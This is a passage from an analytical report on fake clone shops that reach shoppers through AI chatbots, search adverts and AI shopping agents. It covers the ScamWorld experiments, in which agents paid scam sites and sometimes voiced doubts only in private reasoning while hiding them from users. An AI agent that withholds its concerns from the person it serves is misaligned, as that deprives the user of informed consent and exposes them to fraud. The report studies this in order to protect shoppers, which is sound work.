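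Newer research hasn't filled this gap. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google Search with Gemini and with AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its results. Both AI products were significantly less likely than ordinary search to draw on popular websites, and AI Overviews used more sites from outside the 100,000 most visited. A new clone shop would be one of these less popular sites, so this difference could make clones more likely to appear. But many honest small businesses also have less popular sites, and the paper didn't compare how safe the sites were.

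The 2026 study of search spam by Chen, Hong and colleagues also favoured AI search, but the researchers had chosen pages that already ranked on Google. No study has yet compared chatbots and search engines using the same brands on the same day, counting the clone shops in adverts as well as results.

### A fake ALDI shop at the top of Google

Such a test would need to include adverts because a fraudster can buy a place above the results. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a 2026 case that began with a Google search for a "rolling tv on wheels". The top sponsored product was a television for A$124.25. The advert led to a page with the same television and price, which after about a second redirected to a fake shop for the supermarket chain ALDI at a different web address. There the price had dropped to $86.53, and counters suggested that stock was running out. The shop's contact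 page displayed four trust certificates that named no issuer.

Google's AI Overview correctly stated that ALDI did not sell a television on wheels, which would have exposed the scam. But Google had sold the scammer an advert in the best position on the page, in the traditional part of the search results. This one case can't show how often Google's adverts lead to clone shops, but it does show that avoiding chatbots is not enough to avoid them.

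In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes a milder version of the same problem. When Which? asked about claiming a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies notorious for high fees alongside the free government service. Earlier in 2025, Which? had criticised ordinary search engines for carrying adverts for similar companies, including US visa services that charged over 400% more than the official price. Laughlin expected AI search to develop its own commercial models. OpenAI now takes adverts, so comparisons from 2025 may miss one way for fake shops to reach ChatGPT's users.

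### How few fake shops browsers catch

Someone who clicks on a bad link has one more automatic defence, the full-page warning that a browser shows when it recognises a dangerous site. Google Safe Browsing supplies these warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) found in *7 Days Later* that it detected only 18.4% of phishing sites, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other details, and took an average of 4.5 days. Half of the sites were offline within about five and a half hours, and 84% were offline by the time Safe Browsing would have flagged them.

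Coverage of fake shops seems to be even worse. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, built an AI system that investigates suspicious websites, and ran it on newly registered web addresses throughout most of October 2026. Among the 4,042 scam sites it found were 793 that ran online-purchase scams. The researchers checked whether browsers and security tools were warning visitors about these sites when the system identified them, and again over the following week:

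| Protection | Warned at first | Warned within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 11.2% | 24.8% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 12.4% | 33.1% |
| Norton Safe Web | 14.8% | 40.2% |

Kaur and colleagues reported every site to all four services as soon as they found it, which probably improved the end-of-week figures. For sites that impersonated banks and card companies, Safe Browsing's figure rose from 44.1% to 69.8%. The researchers think that automated defences have concentrated on stolen passwords. A fake shop may never ask for a password, because it can simply take an order and a payment.

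These gaps affect shoppers from Google and ChatGPT equally, so they don't make either one riskier. But they make the choice of links more important, because usually nothing will stop the shopper afterwards. They also suggest that Zhang and colleagues undercounted fake shops in both kinds of search, since VirusTotal relies on security companies too.

### Whether people trust AI answers more

The argument that AI answers are riskier depends largely on how people behave. In September 2025, Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults and found that 51% used AI to search the web. Of those, 47% trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. About a third of all respondents believed that AI drew on authoritative sources.

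This is a lot of trust, but the survey asked about information in general, not links to shops, and Which? didn't publish an equivalent figure for ordinary search. People may trust Google's first result just as much. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that users of traditional search engines can blindly trust the top results.

Experiments that compare behaviour directly are more useful. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) assigned some participants to AI search and others to traditional search. The AI group finished their tasks faster and made fewer queries. This saves time, but a shopper who makes fewer queries has fewer chances to come across the genuine site or a complaint about the fake one. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that citations make people trust AI answers more, and that the number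 and type of citations influence people even when the citations are wrong.

The usual advice to check the source can mislead shoppers when the source is a clone shop. In its reply to Which?, OpenAI recommended that people researching products use ChatGPT's search tool because it "gives you links so you can check for yourself". Following a link is a sensible way to check a claim about broadband rights, but if the link leads to a clone, the shopper will find the same handbag at the same price on a page that looks right. A useful check has to start from a source other than the link, such as the retailer's address on an old receipt.

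Careful checking also misses many scams. Kaur and colleagues gave two people with experience of identifying scam sites up to two minutes to investigate each of 60 malicious sites of various kinds. The pair correctly identified 37, were unsure about 13 and judged 10 to be harmless. An ordinary shopper would presumably do worse. If so, discouraging people from checking does less harm than critics of AI answers suppose, and the links people see matter more.

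People probably check an AI answer somewhat less than a page of search results, but how much extra fraud this causes is unknown. To find out, researchers could show shoppers the same cloned shopping site in an AI answer and in a list of results, and count how many would go on to pay.

### The claim of hundreds of visitors a day

National Trading Standards claimed that AI recommendations were sending the clones hundreds of visitors a day, which would settle much of this question if it were well supported. Its release refers to data from Ask Silver but doesn't explain how anyone counted the visitors, or whether the figure is for each site or for all of them together.

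Several kinds of data could support the claim:

- The clones' own server logs would be the most direct evidence, since they often record which site a visitor came from. The fraudsters and their hosting companies would have these.
- OpenAI may have records of how often people clicked on each link in ChatGPT.
- Commercial services estimate traffic to websites, though their estimates tend to be rough for small sites that have existed for only a few weeks.
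- Ask Silver could have asked the people who submitted the clones how they had found them. That would show whether some came from ChatGPT, but not how many visitors the sites had in total.

Neither organisation has published any of this. Ask Silver would have had difficulty getting the logs or OpenAI's records, so the claim is perhaps most likely based on an outside traffic estimate. If so, others could check it if they had the name of the service and the dates. It would also help to know how many visitors came from Google or social media over the same period, because a clone with 300 visitors a day from ChatGPT and 3,000 from adverts would be mainly an advertising problem.

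Also, only some visitors become victims. If the clones received 300 visitors a day from AI answers for a month, and one in a hundred placed a £50 order, there would be 90 victims and £4,500 in losses, not counting later misuse of their card details. The order rate and the price are both guesses, but if the claim is right, there should be at least some victims for Ask Silver or the authorities to find.

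### Losses traced to an AI answer

The public record so far contains very few cases of people being scammed through AI answers. The clearest one involving a shop is Amanda Caswell's account in Tom's Guide of losing $150 on swimwear that never arrived. She had started shopping with ChatGPT because it let her compare products and find deals in one conversation "instead of opening a dozen browser tabs", which is the change in habits that critics worry about. When she went back to the site to ask about her order, she noticed that it had no contact section, but it still looked professional to her, so a closer look before buying might not have prevented the loss.

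In the other known case, a ChatGPT user asked for a cryptocurrency program and lost about $2,500. Luo and colleagues attribute the code he used to ChatGPT's search feature, so it is less certain that the model had learned the fraudulent address in training. Neither he nor Caswell lost money to the clones that Ask Silver found.

The full total must be far higher than two people and $2,650. Victims may not remember how they reached a fake shop, and banks and police would learn that ChatGPT was involved only if someone asked. Wu and colleagues cite an industry estimate that scams cost people $442 billion in a year, with shopping scams the most common type, but that figure doesn't show how much of the loss began with an AI answer rather than an advert, a text message or an ordinary search.

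Organisations that take fraud reports could ask each victim of a fake shop how they found it, with "an AI chatbot" as one of the possible answers. To say whether chatbots or search engines were riskier, they would also need to know how much people shop through each.

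## When an AI agent makes the purchase

A shopper who follows a ChatGPT link to a clone shop still has to look at the page and decide to pay, but a shopping agent, an AI system that visits shops and buys things for a user, can do both itself. Landymore, covering the Ask Silver report in June 2026, warned that such agents made bad recommendations a more urgent problem, and predicted that scammers would be "lying in wait" if agent shopping became popular.

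Experiments published since then show that agents do pay fraudsters. In ScamWorld, the project that documented the fake ALDI shop, agents went through with the scam in 11% to 35% of attempts, depending on the model. But they identified nearly all of the same sites as scams when asked directly, and a one-sentence warning prevented most of the payments.

### What agents could buy by late 2026

Landymore listed three developments in June. ChatGPT let customers buy things without leaving the chat, Amazon's assistant could automatically order a product once its price dropped below a certain level, and Google was working on a payment protocol, a set of technical rules that lets agents pay on people's behalf. Someone who checks out in ChatGPT is present for the purchase, while Amazon's customer agrees in advance by turning the option on and may not look at the order before it goes through.

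Agents were unreliable shoppers even without fraud. Sina's *伯恩斯坦：AI购物真能自己下单吗* (2026) summarises a test by the research firm Bernstein, which tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Amazon's Alexa and Walmart's Sparky in the first half of the year. None of the five managed to buy even a carton of milk. Payment was the main obstacle, and the assistants often got prices wrong.

The card company Visa got better results in November. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another AI played the customer and stated only some of its needs, so the agent had to ask about the rest, such as whether the television had to work with a child's games console. The agents bought something suitable about 57% of the time. The best two, from Google and Meta, managed 82%, a Claude agent 76% and an OpenAI agent 64%.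 These rates would fit 45 trips per agent, and if so, the Claude agent made only three fewer suitable purchases than each of the top two.

Visa was testing whether agents could find the right product, so most of the failures it found were unsuitable products rather than fake shops. Anthropic's trial of agents that negotiate with each other did not involve fraudsters either, so it did not test whether agents can detect dishonest sellers. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) describes a makeshift marketplace in which 69 of the company's employees each had $100 to spend. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

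It is unclear how many people use such agents. The Swiss report *KI-Agenten helfen jetzt beim Einkauf* (Michel, 2026) found in October that agents could buy entirely on their own at some retailers, but that hardly anyone was using this yet. A month later, CBS News wrote that "millions of Americans" were giving purchases to their agents. Both could be true, since a few million people would still be a small share of American shoppers.

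The risk from clone shops also depends on where an agent can buy. If it can buy only from merchants that an AI company has connected to the company's checkout, a fraudster has to get the clone connected first. An agent that browses the open web can reach a clone through any search result or advert.

### How ScamWorld tested agents

Wu and colleagues wanted to know how agents on the open web respond to fraud designed for people. They rebuilt scam sites on their own computers, with simulated payments, because real scam sites disappear quickly and an agent that fell for one would send real money to criminals.

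The researchers collected 88,009 web addresses that people or organisations had reported as scams. They recovered complete pages from about a tenth of them, nearly half of those through the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. From these they chose 363 sites, generally keeping one from each campaign or template. The sites cover 26 languages and range from online shops to rental deposits, loans, fake jobs and cryptocurrency schemes. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way, since an agent that refused to buy anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

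Each agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as buying an online course. It could see a screenshot, the web address and a list of the page's buttons and text. It could click, type, scroll or report back to the user, with a limit of 60 actions. The researchers counted it as deceived if it took the final step, usually a payment, whatever it said afterwards. If it stopped and warned the user, they counted the scam as detected.

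Six models each attempted 377 tasks on the scam sites, with one run per task. They paid or otherwise went through with the scam in 492 of the 2,262 runs, or about 22%.

| Model | Deceived, all scams | Deceived, non-delivery fraud | Deceived, brand and authority impersonation | Completed task on legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 16% | 10% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 24% | 11% | 100% |
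| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 27% | 11% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 36% | 14% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 33% | 13% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 49% | 23% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived less often than Claude Haiku 5.5, although both models detected 79% of the scams. This was mainly because 10% of Luna's runs ended without either a payment or a warning, compared with 4% of Haiku's, and most of those were failures to operate the website.

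### The scams most like a clone shop

The Russell & Bromley and Dunelm clones used real retailers' names and took money for goods that never arrived, so the closest categories are brand impersonation and non-delivery fraud. The agents did much worse on non-delivery fraud than on brand impersonation.

The non-delivery category also includes fake pet breeders and sellers of unlicensed medicine. Luna was never deceived by either, which lowers its overall rate. On the 37 sites that offered ordinary goods or services but would not supply them, the rates ranged from 24% for Luna to 47% for DeepSeek. This result is probably the most relevant to clone shops, although 37 sites is a small number.

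The impersonation category includes false regulators and fake computer warnings, which don't look much like shops, so its lower rates may not mean that a borrowed brand name makes a fake shop easier for an agent to spot. Wu and colleagues found that the kind of request also mattered, with agents going ahead in 28% of scams that involved a payment and only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent might therefore pay a clone shop with a saved card but refuse if it had to type in the card number.

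The results also varied widely between sites. Just over half of the scam sites (186) deceived none of the six models, while 13 deceived all of them. The sites that were hardest to detect looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment, as a good clone of a real site does.

### Agents that noticed a problem and paid anyway

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues asked the same models to look around each site and classify it as legitimate or a scam. The models correctly identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. Each model wrongly flagged between 0% and 9% of the legitimate sites.

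This doesn't prove that the agents knew about the fraud when they paid, since asking a model directly also shows it what to look for. The records of the runs provide better evidence, because in 220 of the 492 deceived runs (45%), the agent named a specific risk on the site before it went ahead. One agent was asked to book a rental on a site that wanted a $150 deposit sent to a private owner and stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. The agent questioned the deposit but still sent it.

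Agents that had doubts but still paid usually gave the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay any fee within it. Agents that stopped often interpreted the same request the opposite way, pointing out that the user had not agreed to the website's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Explanations like these are not a reliable guide to what caused the behaviour, but they fit the finding that agents could recognise most of the sites when asked.

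A user might not hear about these doubts. In 164 of the 220 runs, the concern appeared in the model's private reasoning but in none of the messages it wrote as it worked. If an agent asks its user to approve "one Russell & Bromley handbag, £60", the user sees the right brand and an attractive price, and will probably say yes. A confirmation step would be much more useful if it also showed the shop's web address and anything that had made the agent suspicious.

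### What a warning changed

Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, warning that some sites might be scams and telling the agent to check before it paid or gave out details. In tests with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, the share of runs in which the agent was deceived fell from about 25% to under 2%, and from 34% to 2% on tasks that involved payments.

The warning stopped few tasks on the legitimate sites. The three models completed all 159 without it and 154 with it, a drop of 3 percentage points. Four of the five lost tasks were Qwen's. Losing even 3% of orders would be noticeable for an honest shop, and 53 legitimate sites are too few to measure the drop precisely. But most shoppers would gladly accept an occasional refusal in exchange for so much less fraud.

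The warning seems to work by changing how the agent understands its task. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no net effect. It changed 77 runs from deceived to detected, but 61 from detected to deceived.

### Whether this would work against a good clone

The warning told agents to check, and Wu and colleagues made sure that a sign of the fraud appeared on screen before the final step. About half of the original pages already contained such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the rest. This was reasonable, since nobody can fairly blame an agent for missing something the page doesn't show. But a careful copy of Dunelm's website may contain no visible sign except its address.

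The agents made little use of web addresses. When the researchers hid the addresses, deception rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. Of the runs in which an agent detected a scam, only 3.2% cited the address alone, while almost all cited something on the page. Relying on the page is sensible for an investment site promising an 8,000% return, but not for "duneilmuk", where the page may be a perfect copy and the clue is the extra "i" in the address.

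The agents also did not look outside the scam site for information. The researchers explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to use a search engine and some website-checking services, but neither used them in 100 runs. Agents rarely investigated the site itself either. Only 13 of the 492 runs in which an agent was deceived included a visit to an "About", terms, reviews or contact page after the warning sign had appeared. Amanda Caswell did not notice that the fake swimwear shop she bought from had no contact section until after she had paid, and these agents would mostly have missed it too.

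So ScamWorld may understate how often agents would pay a well-made clone. It could also overstate the problem for agents in general, because most of the models it tested were smaller and cheaper than their makers' best. Anthropic calls Haiku its smallest model, for example. Larger models might be more careful, but they cost more to run, and companies may not want to use them for shopping. The security company F-Secure built a shopping agent for a different test, of malicious instructions hidden in a marketplace's comments. In *Can AI shopping agents be trusted*, the agent's developer explains that he chose Haiku because he didn't expect future shopping agents to use newer, more expensive models.

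ScamWorld also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether handing a purchase to an agent makes fraud more likely. People misjudge such sites too, as the experienced pair in the *ReDence* study did. An agent that stops at 78% of scam sites might be safer than a hurried shopper. A study could test this by giving people the same requests on the same rebuilt sites.

### The 6,156 shopping trips

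A second test, published on 25 November 2026, produced a higher figure. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine AI models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips in total and showed them a deal he considered obviously fake. They bought it on 37% of the trips, or nearly 2,300 times. Claude Opus, a larger model than Haiku, was the only one that never bought it.

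If each model made the same number of trips, each made 684, and the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. The differences between models were therefore large, as in ScamWorld. For Opus, no purchases in 684 trips would suggest a true rate below about 0.4% for deals like this one, but we can learn little about other deals by repeating this test.

This also makes the 37% hard to compare with ScamWorld's 22%. ScamWorld's sites deceived anywhere from none to all six of the models, so a single deal could easily produce a rate well above or below the average. The figure would also depend on what honest offers the agents could choose instead and how strongly the request encouraged them to look for a bargain. An agent told to find the lowest price has a reason to choose a fake shop, which can advertise 80% off because it never has to deliver the goods.

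Still, the result for Opus is encouraging. It suggests that shopping agents can avoid obvious fakes, at least when the user pays for a stronger model.

### Why the rates can't simply be multiplied

Podqi found a risky site in about 9% of chatbot answers, and ScamWorld's agents went through with the scam in about 22% of runs. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that about 2% of agents' purchases would go to fraudsters. The correct formula does have that shape:

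share of trips that end in a payment to a clone = share that reach a clone × share that pay once there

Podqi's 9% figure doesn't measure how often a shopping agent would choose a cloned site. An answer that mentions a risky site usually contains other links, which the agent may choose instead, and the answer may also include a warning. Podqi's count also wasn't limited to clones, and its questions didn't come from people using agents to shop.

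The 22% isn't quite the second term either. ScamWorld starts with the agent on the scam site, and Wu and colleagues say they did not model how it got there. They also chose sites to cover many kinds of fraud, including fake jobs and investment schemes, rather than to match what a shopper's agent would come across.

The way an agent finds a site could make a large difference. The hardest fifth of ScamWorld's sites accounted for 67% of the deceived runs. That works out at roughly:

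- hardest fifth: 0.67 × 492 ÷ 452 ≈ 73% of runs deceived
- all other sites: 0.33 × 492 ÷ 1,810 ≈ 9% of runs deceived

If search engines and chatbots filter out crude scams but let through clones that look like ordinary shops, agents will mostly encounter scams that are hard to detect, and the right figure could be much closer to 73% than to 22%. But an agent that compared several shops before choosing one might avoid the clone, and the ScamWorld agents had no opportunity to compare shops.

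A better test would have the agent find the shop itself. Researchers could ask it to buy a Russell & Bromley handbag, then block the payment at the last moment. Repeating this for Podqi's 151 brands would measure both terms together and show whether agents are more likely to buy from a shop they found themselves.

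## Who should keep shoppers away from fake shops

AI companies should do most of the work of preventing payments to clone shops, because each check they make protects everyone who asks a similar question, not just one shopper. Retailers should tell them which addresses are genuine, and banks should refund people who still get caught. Most public advice so far has been for shoppers, whose own checks make sense as a last defence. UK and EU law probably already requires ChatGPT to do some of this prevention, although regulators haven't mentioned fake shops in their announcements about chatbots.

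### Shoppers

The shopper is the only person present at every purchase, whichever search engine, advert or chatbot led to the shop. Advising shoppers also costs little and can start immediately. Alex Somervell of Ask Silver said that an AI recommendation could be the start of someone's research but not the end. Landymore reports that Trevor West, Podqi's chief executive, told The Verge that people should verify the source before they enter card details.

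National Trading Standards (NTS) published eight checks with its announcement. The table applies them to what is publicly known about the Russell & Bromley clones.

| NTS advice | How it works on the clones |
|---|---|
| Be cautious of prices far below what you'd expect | Catches 80% discounts, but a failed retailer might really be holding a clearance sale |
| Use a scam checker | Works if the checker knows the address or spots a warning sign |
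| Look at review websites | Can mislead, because the real company has genuine reviews |
| Check the domain name for misspellings, extra characters or unusual endings | Catches some clones and misses others |
| Look for bad spelling, poor images or awkward layouts | Fails on a good copy |
| Look for details of the registered company | Helps only if the shopper looks the company up elsewhere |
| Look for shipping, privacy and returns policies | Fails if the fraudster copied them |
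| Check that the checkout offers secure payment, such as credit cards or PayPal | Fails if the clone takes cards |

The spelling and layout check is the most out of date. Bad English used to be a common sign of a bogus shop, but AI can now produce polished text in seconds, according to *Essential tips to stay safe when shopping online* (Lipson, 2019), a Which? guide since updated to cover AI. Kathy Stokes, who runs fraud prevention at AARP, says AI removes every red flag, including missing contact information. A clone's operator may not even need AI, since they can copy the real shop's text and photographs.

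Checking the address works better, but the shopper has to know the right one. A close look reveals an obvious mistake in "duneilmuk", but not in "russellandbromleylondon", since a British shoe company could plausibly use "London" in its address. "Russell-and-bromley.com" is even harder to spot. The retailer's own address was "russellandbromley.co.uk", so this clone differed only in its hyphens and its ".com" ending, which is the most common one.

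Even the address without hyphens could have misled people. Forum's *Russell & Bromley Limited v. KIM H. SUK*, a 2017 domain dispute decision, records that a stranger had registered the ".com" version in 2003 and was using it to advertise competitors. For more than a decade, someone who knew the brand and guessed its address could have ended up on the wrong site.

Lipson also suggests looking up when the address was registered, a useful check that NTS left out. Which?'s *Shoppers lured in by bogus fashion boutique* describes a shop whose operators claimed more than 30 years in business on a site registered that November. A shop that uses the name of a firm founded around 1880 but has an address registered this spring deserves the same suspicion. The check can mislead, though, because a genuine relaunch may use a new address, and a fraudster can buy an abandoned one that was registered years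 ago.

A clone can display the real company's name and number, but a company check can still help if the shopper does it away from the site. Anyone who looked up Russell & Bromley in the public record after January 2026 would have found that it was in administration, which doesn't fit with a busy online shop.

The most reliable method is to find out who owns the brand now and start from that company's website. A search for news about Russell & Bromley would have led shoppers to Next. Next had no online shop under the Russell & Bromley name yet, so every site that looked like one was suspect. Dunelm shoppers can use the retailer's usual website or its app. Asking the chatbot for the official site is not an independent check, as the Kohl's example showed.

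NTS calls the scam checkers from Get Safe Online and Ask Silver, its partner in the announcement, "approved tools" but doesn't say who approved them. Ask Silver's free checker may well be good, but the release gives no figures for how many new fake shops it catches or how many honest shops it flags. Browser warnings missed most new fake shops in the *ReDence* study. Ask Silver could show whether its checker does better by running it on new clones the day they appear.

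Even good advice takes time to follow. If 5% of answers to questions like Podqi's recommend a risky site, a shopper has to check about 20 answers to avoid one such site. At three minutes each, that takes an hour, and the shopper finds nothing wrong with 19 of the 20. Most people will stop well before then, and those who carry on will still make mistakes, as the experienced pair in *ReDence* did.

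### Retailers

Retailers know which web addresses are theirs, own the trademarks that the clones copy, and lose customers to the fraud. They also have legal means that shoppers lack for removing a clone.

At least two companies can act against a fake shop. The hosting company stores the site's pages and can take them offline. The registrar sells the web address and can suspend it so that it stops working. The imitated retailer normally sends both companies screenshots and proof of its trademark. Since April 2024, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, has required registrars for endings such as ".com" to act promptly on well-evidenced reports of phishing. All five addresses that NTS published end in ".com". A clone shop that tricks people into entering card details is arguably phishing, though a registrar might treat it as a trademark dispute.

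If neither company acts, the retailer can bring a case under ICANN's dispute policy. It has to prove three things:

- The address is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
- The holder has no legitimate right to it.
- The holder registered it and is using it in bad faith.

Russell & Bromley did this in 2017 against a shop very like the ones Ask Silver found. According to Forum's *Russell & Bromley Limited v. Li Wei Wei*, the site used the brand's name with the ending ".store", passed itself off as the retailer, and took card payments for orders that never arrived. The holder didn't reply, so the panellist accepted the retailer's account. The dates show how slow the process is even when nobody contests it:

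| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April | The holder registers the address |
| 4 October | Russell & Bromley files its complaint |
| 11 October | Forum notifies the holder |
| 31 October | The deadline for a reply passes |
| 3 November | Forum appoints a panellist |
| 17 November | The panellist orders the transfer |

The case took 44 days, and the address was already six months old when it began. Under the policy, the registrar then waits ten business days before transferring the address, in case the losing side goes to court. A clone shop could make all its money in that time. But a transfer lasts, because the retailer then owns the address. If only the hosting company acts, the fraudster can move the same shop to another host and keep the address.

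The case also shows that fraudsters were cloning Russell & Bromley nearly nine years before it went into administration, so the name was already valuable to them.

Retailers can't practically register every likely address in advance. The four Russell & Bromley clones on the NTS list used three versions of the name. Those three versions alone would give 1,500 addresses when combined with 50 plausible extra words and ten common endings, and a fraudster needs only one that the retailer missed.

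A company that buys a failed brand has an easier option. Next bought the domain names as well as the brand, so it could put a notice at the old address saying that the online shop had closed, that Next now owned the name, and that any other site selling under it was fake. It could also redirect visitors to a similar notice on its own site. Search engines usually take a permanent redirect to mean that a page has moved, and they pass much of the old page's standing to the new one. The notice would then have a good chance of appearing when ChatGPT searched for the brand.

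Next's customer page covered outstanding orders, gift cards and the change of ownership, but it didn't warn customers about clones. After its own collapse, Wilko told Which? that all its sales were taking place in shops, which meant that any website claiming to sell its stock was fake. Next could have said almost the same about Russell & Bromley, and a chatbot could have repeated it.

This would cost little compared with what Next paid for the brand. Next also has good reason to make it routine. Sky News' *Uncertain future for 33 Russell & Bromley shops* (2026) lists Cath Kidston, Joules and Seraphine among the brands Next had already bought, and fraudsters had cloned Joules too. WIPO's *Next Group Plc v. Якимов Максим Владимирович/Yakimov Maxim Vladimirovich* shows that Next has experience with web address disputes, having filed a complaint in 2023 through a company that specialises in protecting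 brands online.

A notice that the shop had closed might not have kept clones out of ChatGPT's answer. Ask Silver asked for popular bags, and the notice would have listed no bags or prices, so ChatGPT might still have used a clone for the products. Even Dunelm's working website didn't keep clones out of ChatGPT's answers. But a notice would at least have given ChatGPT a page that contradicted the clone.

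If retailers had the main responsibility for stopping fake shops, the brands with the biggest problem would have the least money to deal with it. Small brands had about twice the rate of risky links in Podqi's test, and they often can't pay a company like Netcraft to find and remove clones before customers see them, as a large bank can.

### AI companies

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity decide which sites their tools recommend, and can change that for millions of people at once. They could argue that they didn't build the fake shops and that search engines link to them too. That defence is reasonable when a fake shop appears as one source among several. It is much weaker when the tool describes a site as official or its goods as authentic, as Perplexity did with the fake Stüssy shop, because the company's own product is then endorsing the shop.

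The companies have committed to little in public. OpenAI's reply in June was about removing the reported clones from its index. In November, Google and OpenAI said they were still improving their tools, and Perplexity defended its record, but Antipov reports no specific new check, target or date from any of them.

Removing a site after a report has one great advantage, which is that somebody has already looked at it, so the company is unlikely to remove an honest shop. The disadvantage is the delay:

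people exposed = visitors a day × days until removal

Suppose a clone gets 200 visitors a day from AI answers. If recognising, reporting and removing it takes ten days, 2,000 people will have visited. A check that caught it on the second day would have prevented 1,800 of those visits. Each company also has to act separately, since deleting a clone from OpenAI's index doesn't remove it from Gemini or Perplexity.

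Checks before display could avoid most of the delay, but each would also catch some honest shops. The age of the address is probably the easiest to check. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 shops in a tool's search results are clones, that 90% of the clones have addresses less than six months old, and that 3% of the honest shops do too. The check would flag 90 clones and 297 honest shops:

- clones: 0.90 × 100 = 90
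- honest shops: 0.03 × 9,900 = 297

These invented figures illustrate a real problem. Clones are rare, so wrongly flagging even a small share of honest shops produces more false alarms than correct ones. Blocking every new web address would therefore hurt many new businesses.

The tool would work much better if it flagged only addresses that are new, contain a well-known brand's name and are not on a list of that brand's real addresses. Few honest new shops would meet all three conditions. The Russell & Bromley clones would meet the second and third, and very likely the first. To catch "Duneilmuk", the check would have to allow for misspellings. It would also flag some legitimate resellers, and perhaps a relaunched brand on a new address, so the company should have someone review the result or ask the retailer before blocking a site permanently.

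Lists of known scams have few false alarms but, like browser warnings, miss most new fake shops. A shared list would still prevent the same clone from spreading from one AI tool to the next, and NTS could have contributed five addresses on the day of its announcement.

The strictest option is to show buying links only for merchants whose identity the AI company has verified. This would have excluded all the Russell & Bromley clones, because none of their operators could have proved they owned the brand. But it would also exclude honest small shops that hadn't applied, and give AI companies a lot of power over who can sell online. A reasonable compromise would be to verify a shop before calling it "official" or letting an agent pay it, and to show other shops as ordinary links with a note that nobody has confirmed who runs them.

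Warnings harm honest shops less than blocking does. In Podqi's test, ChatGPT warned shoppers in about a quarter of its risky answers, and in ScamWorld a one-sentence warning to agents prevented most of the payments. But for a person, a warning beside a clickable link is a strange compromise. If there is good reason to think a shop is fake, the tool should usually leave the link out, unless the user asked about that site.

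Some AI companies already do more than others to keep shoppers away from fake shops, which is the best evidence that the rest could too. Netcraft tested four tools and concluded from the differences between them that their safety features were unequal. If all three tools in Podqi's test had matched Gemini, the overall rate would have fallen by more than half, from 9% to 4%, without any new technology. Gemini may have done better partly because it recommended fewer shops rather than because it chose them better, so a fair comparison would also count how many genuine shops each tool found.

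### What UK and EU law requires

Laws could give AI companies a reason to check shops before a newspaper asks about them. In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, places duties on "search services". The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* gives the definition of a search engine as a service or function that lets users search more than one website or database.

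Ofcom's open letter of November 2024 treats generative AI tools as search services if they let people search several websites, as ChatGPT's web search does. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, this includes tools that give "live" internet results on their own platform rather than within an existing search engine.

Ofcom later sounded less certain. In November 2025, *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that the regulator had admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, and that its official Mark Bunting had called its approach "case by case". A month later, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) repeated that chatbots meeting the definition of a search service must follow the rules. It added that the rules don't cover chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, don't search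 multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

These positions are compatible because a chatbot that answers only from its training can fall outside the Act, while one that searches the web falls inside it, and ChatGPT does both. So the dispute over how the clones got into the answers also matters legally. If ChatGPT found them by searching, as the evidence suggests, they are the sort of content the search duties were written to cover. OpenAI would have a better argument that those duties didn't apply if the model had produced the addresses from poisoned training data without searching.

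The Act also covers this kind of fraud. Search services must take proportionate steps to minimise the risk of users encountering "priority" illegal content, and the Act's priority offences include fraud by false representation. A shop that poses as Russell & Bromley and takes money for bags it will never send is a clear example. The duty extends to pages that people reach by clicking on a search result, so OpenAI couldn't easily avoid it by arguing that the fraud took place on someone else's site.

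But a duty to take proportionate steps doesn't require a company to be right every time, so one clone in one answer wouldn't prove that OpenAI had broken the law. Ofcom would have to look at how the company assesses and responds to the risk of fraud. The Act lets Ofcom fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but the fines don't go to the victims.

Ofcom has focused on other harms. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, by the law firm Katten, reports investigations into more than 90 platforms and six fines in less than a year. One fine was for an AI "nudification" site that lacked strong age checks. Two newer cases concern X's chatbot Grok and an AI service called Joi.com. Ofcom's December guidance also concentrates on child safety, self-harm and abusive images, and doesn't mention fraud by chatbots. These priorities are easy to defend, but they leave AI companies with little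 indication of what Ofcom expects them to do about fake shops.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, because OpenAI had declared that it had at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which counts as a search engine because it can respond to people's queries, including by searching the web.

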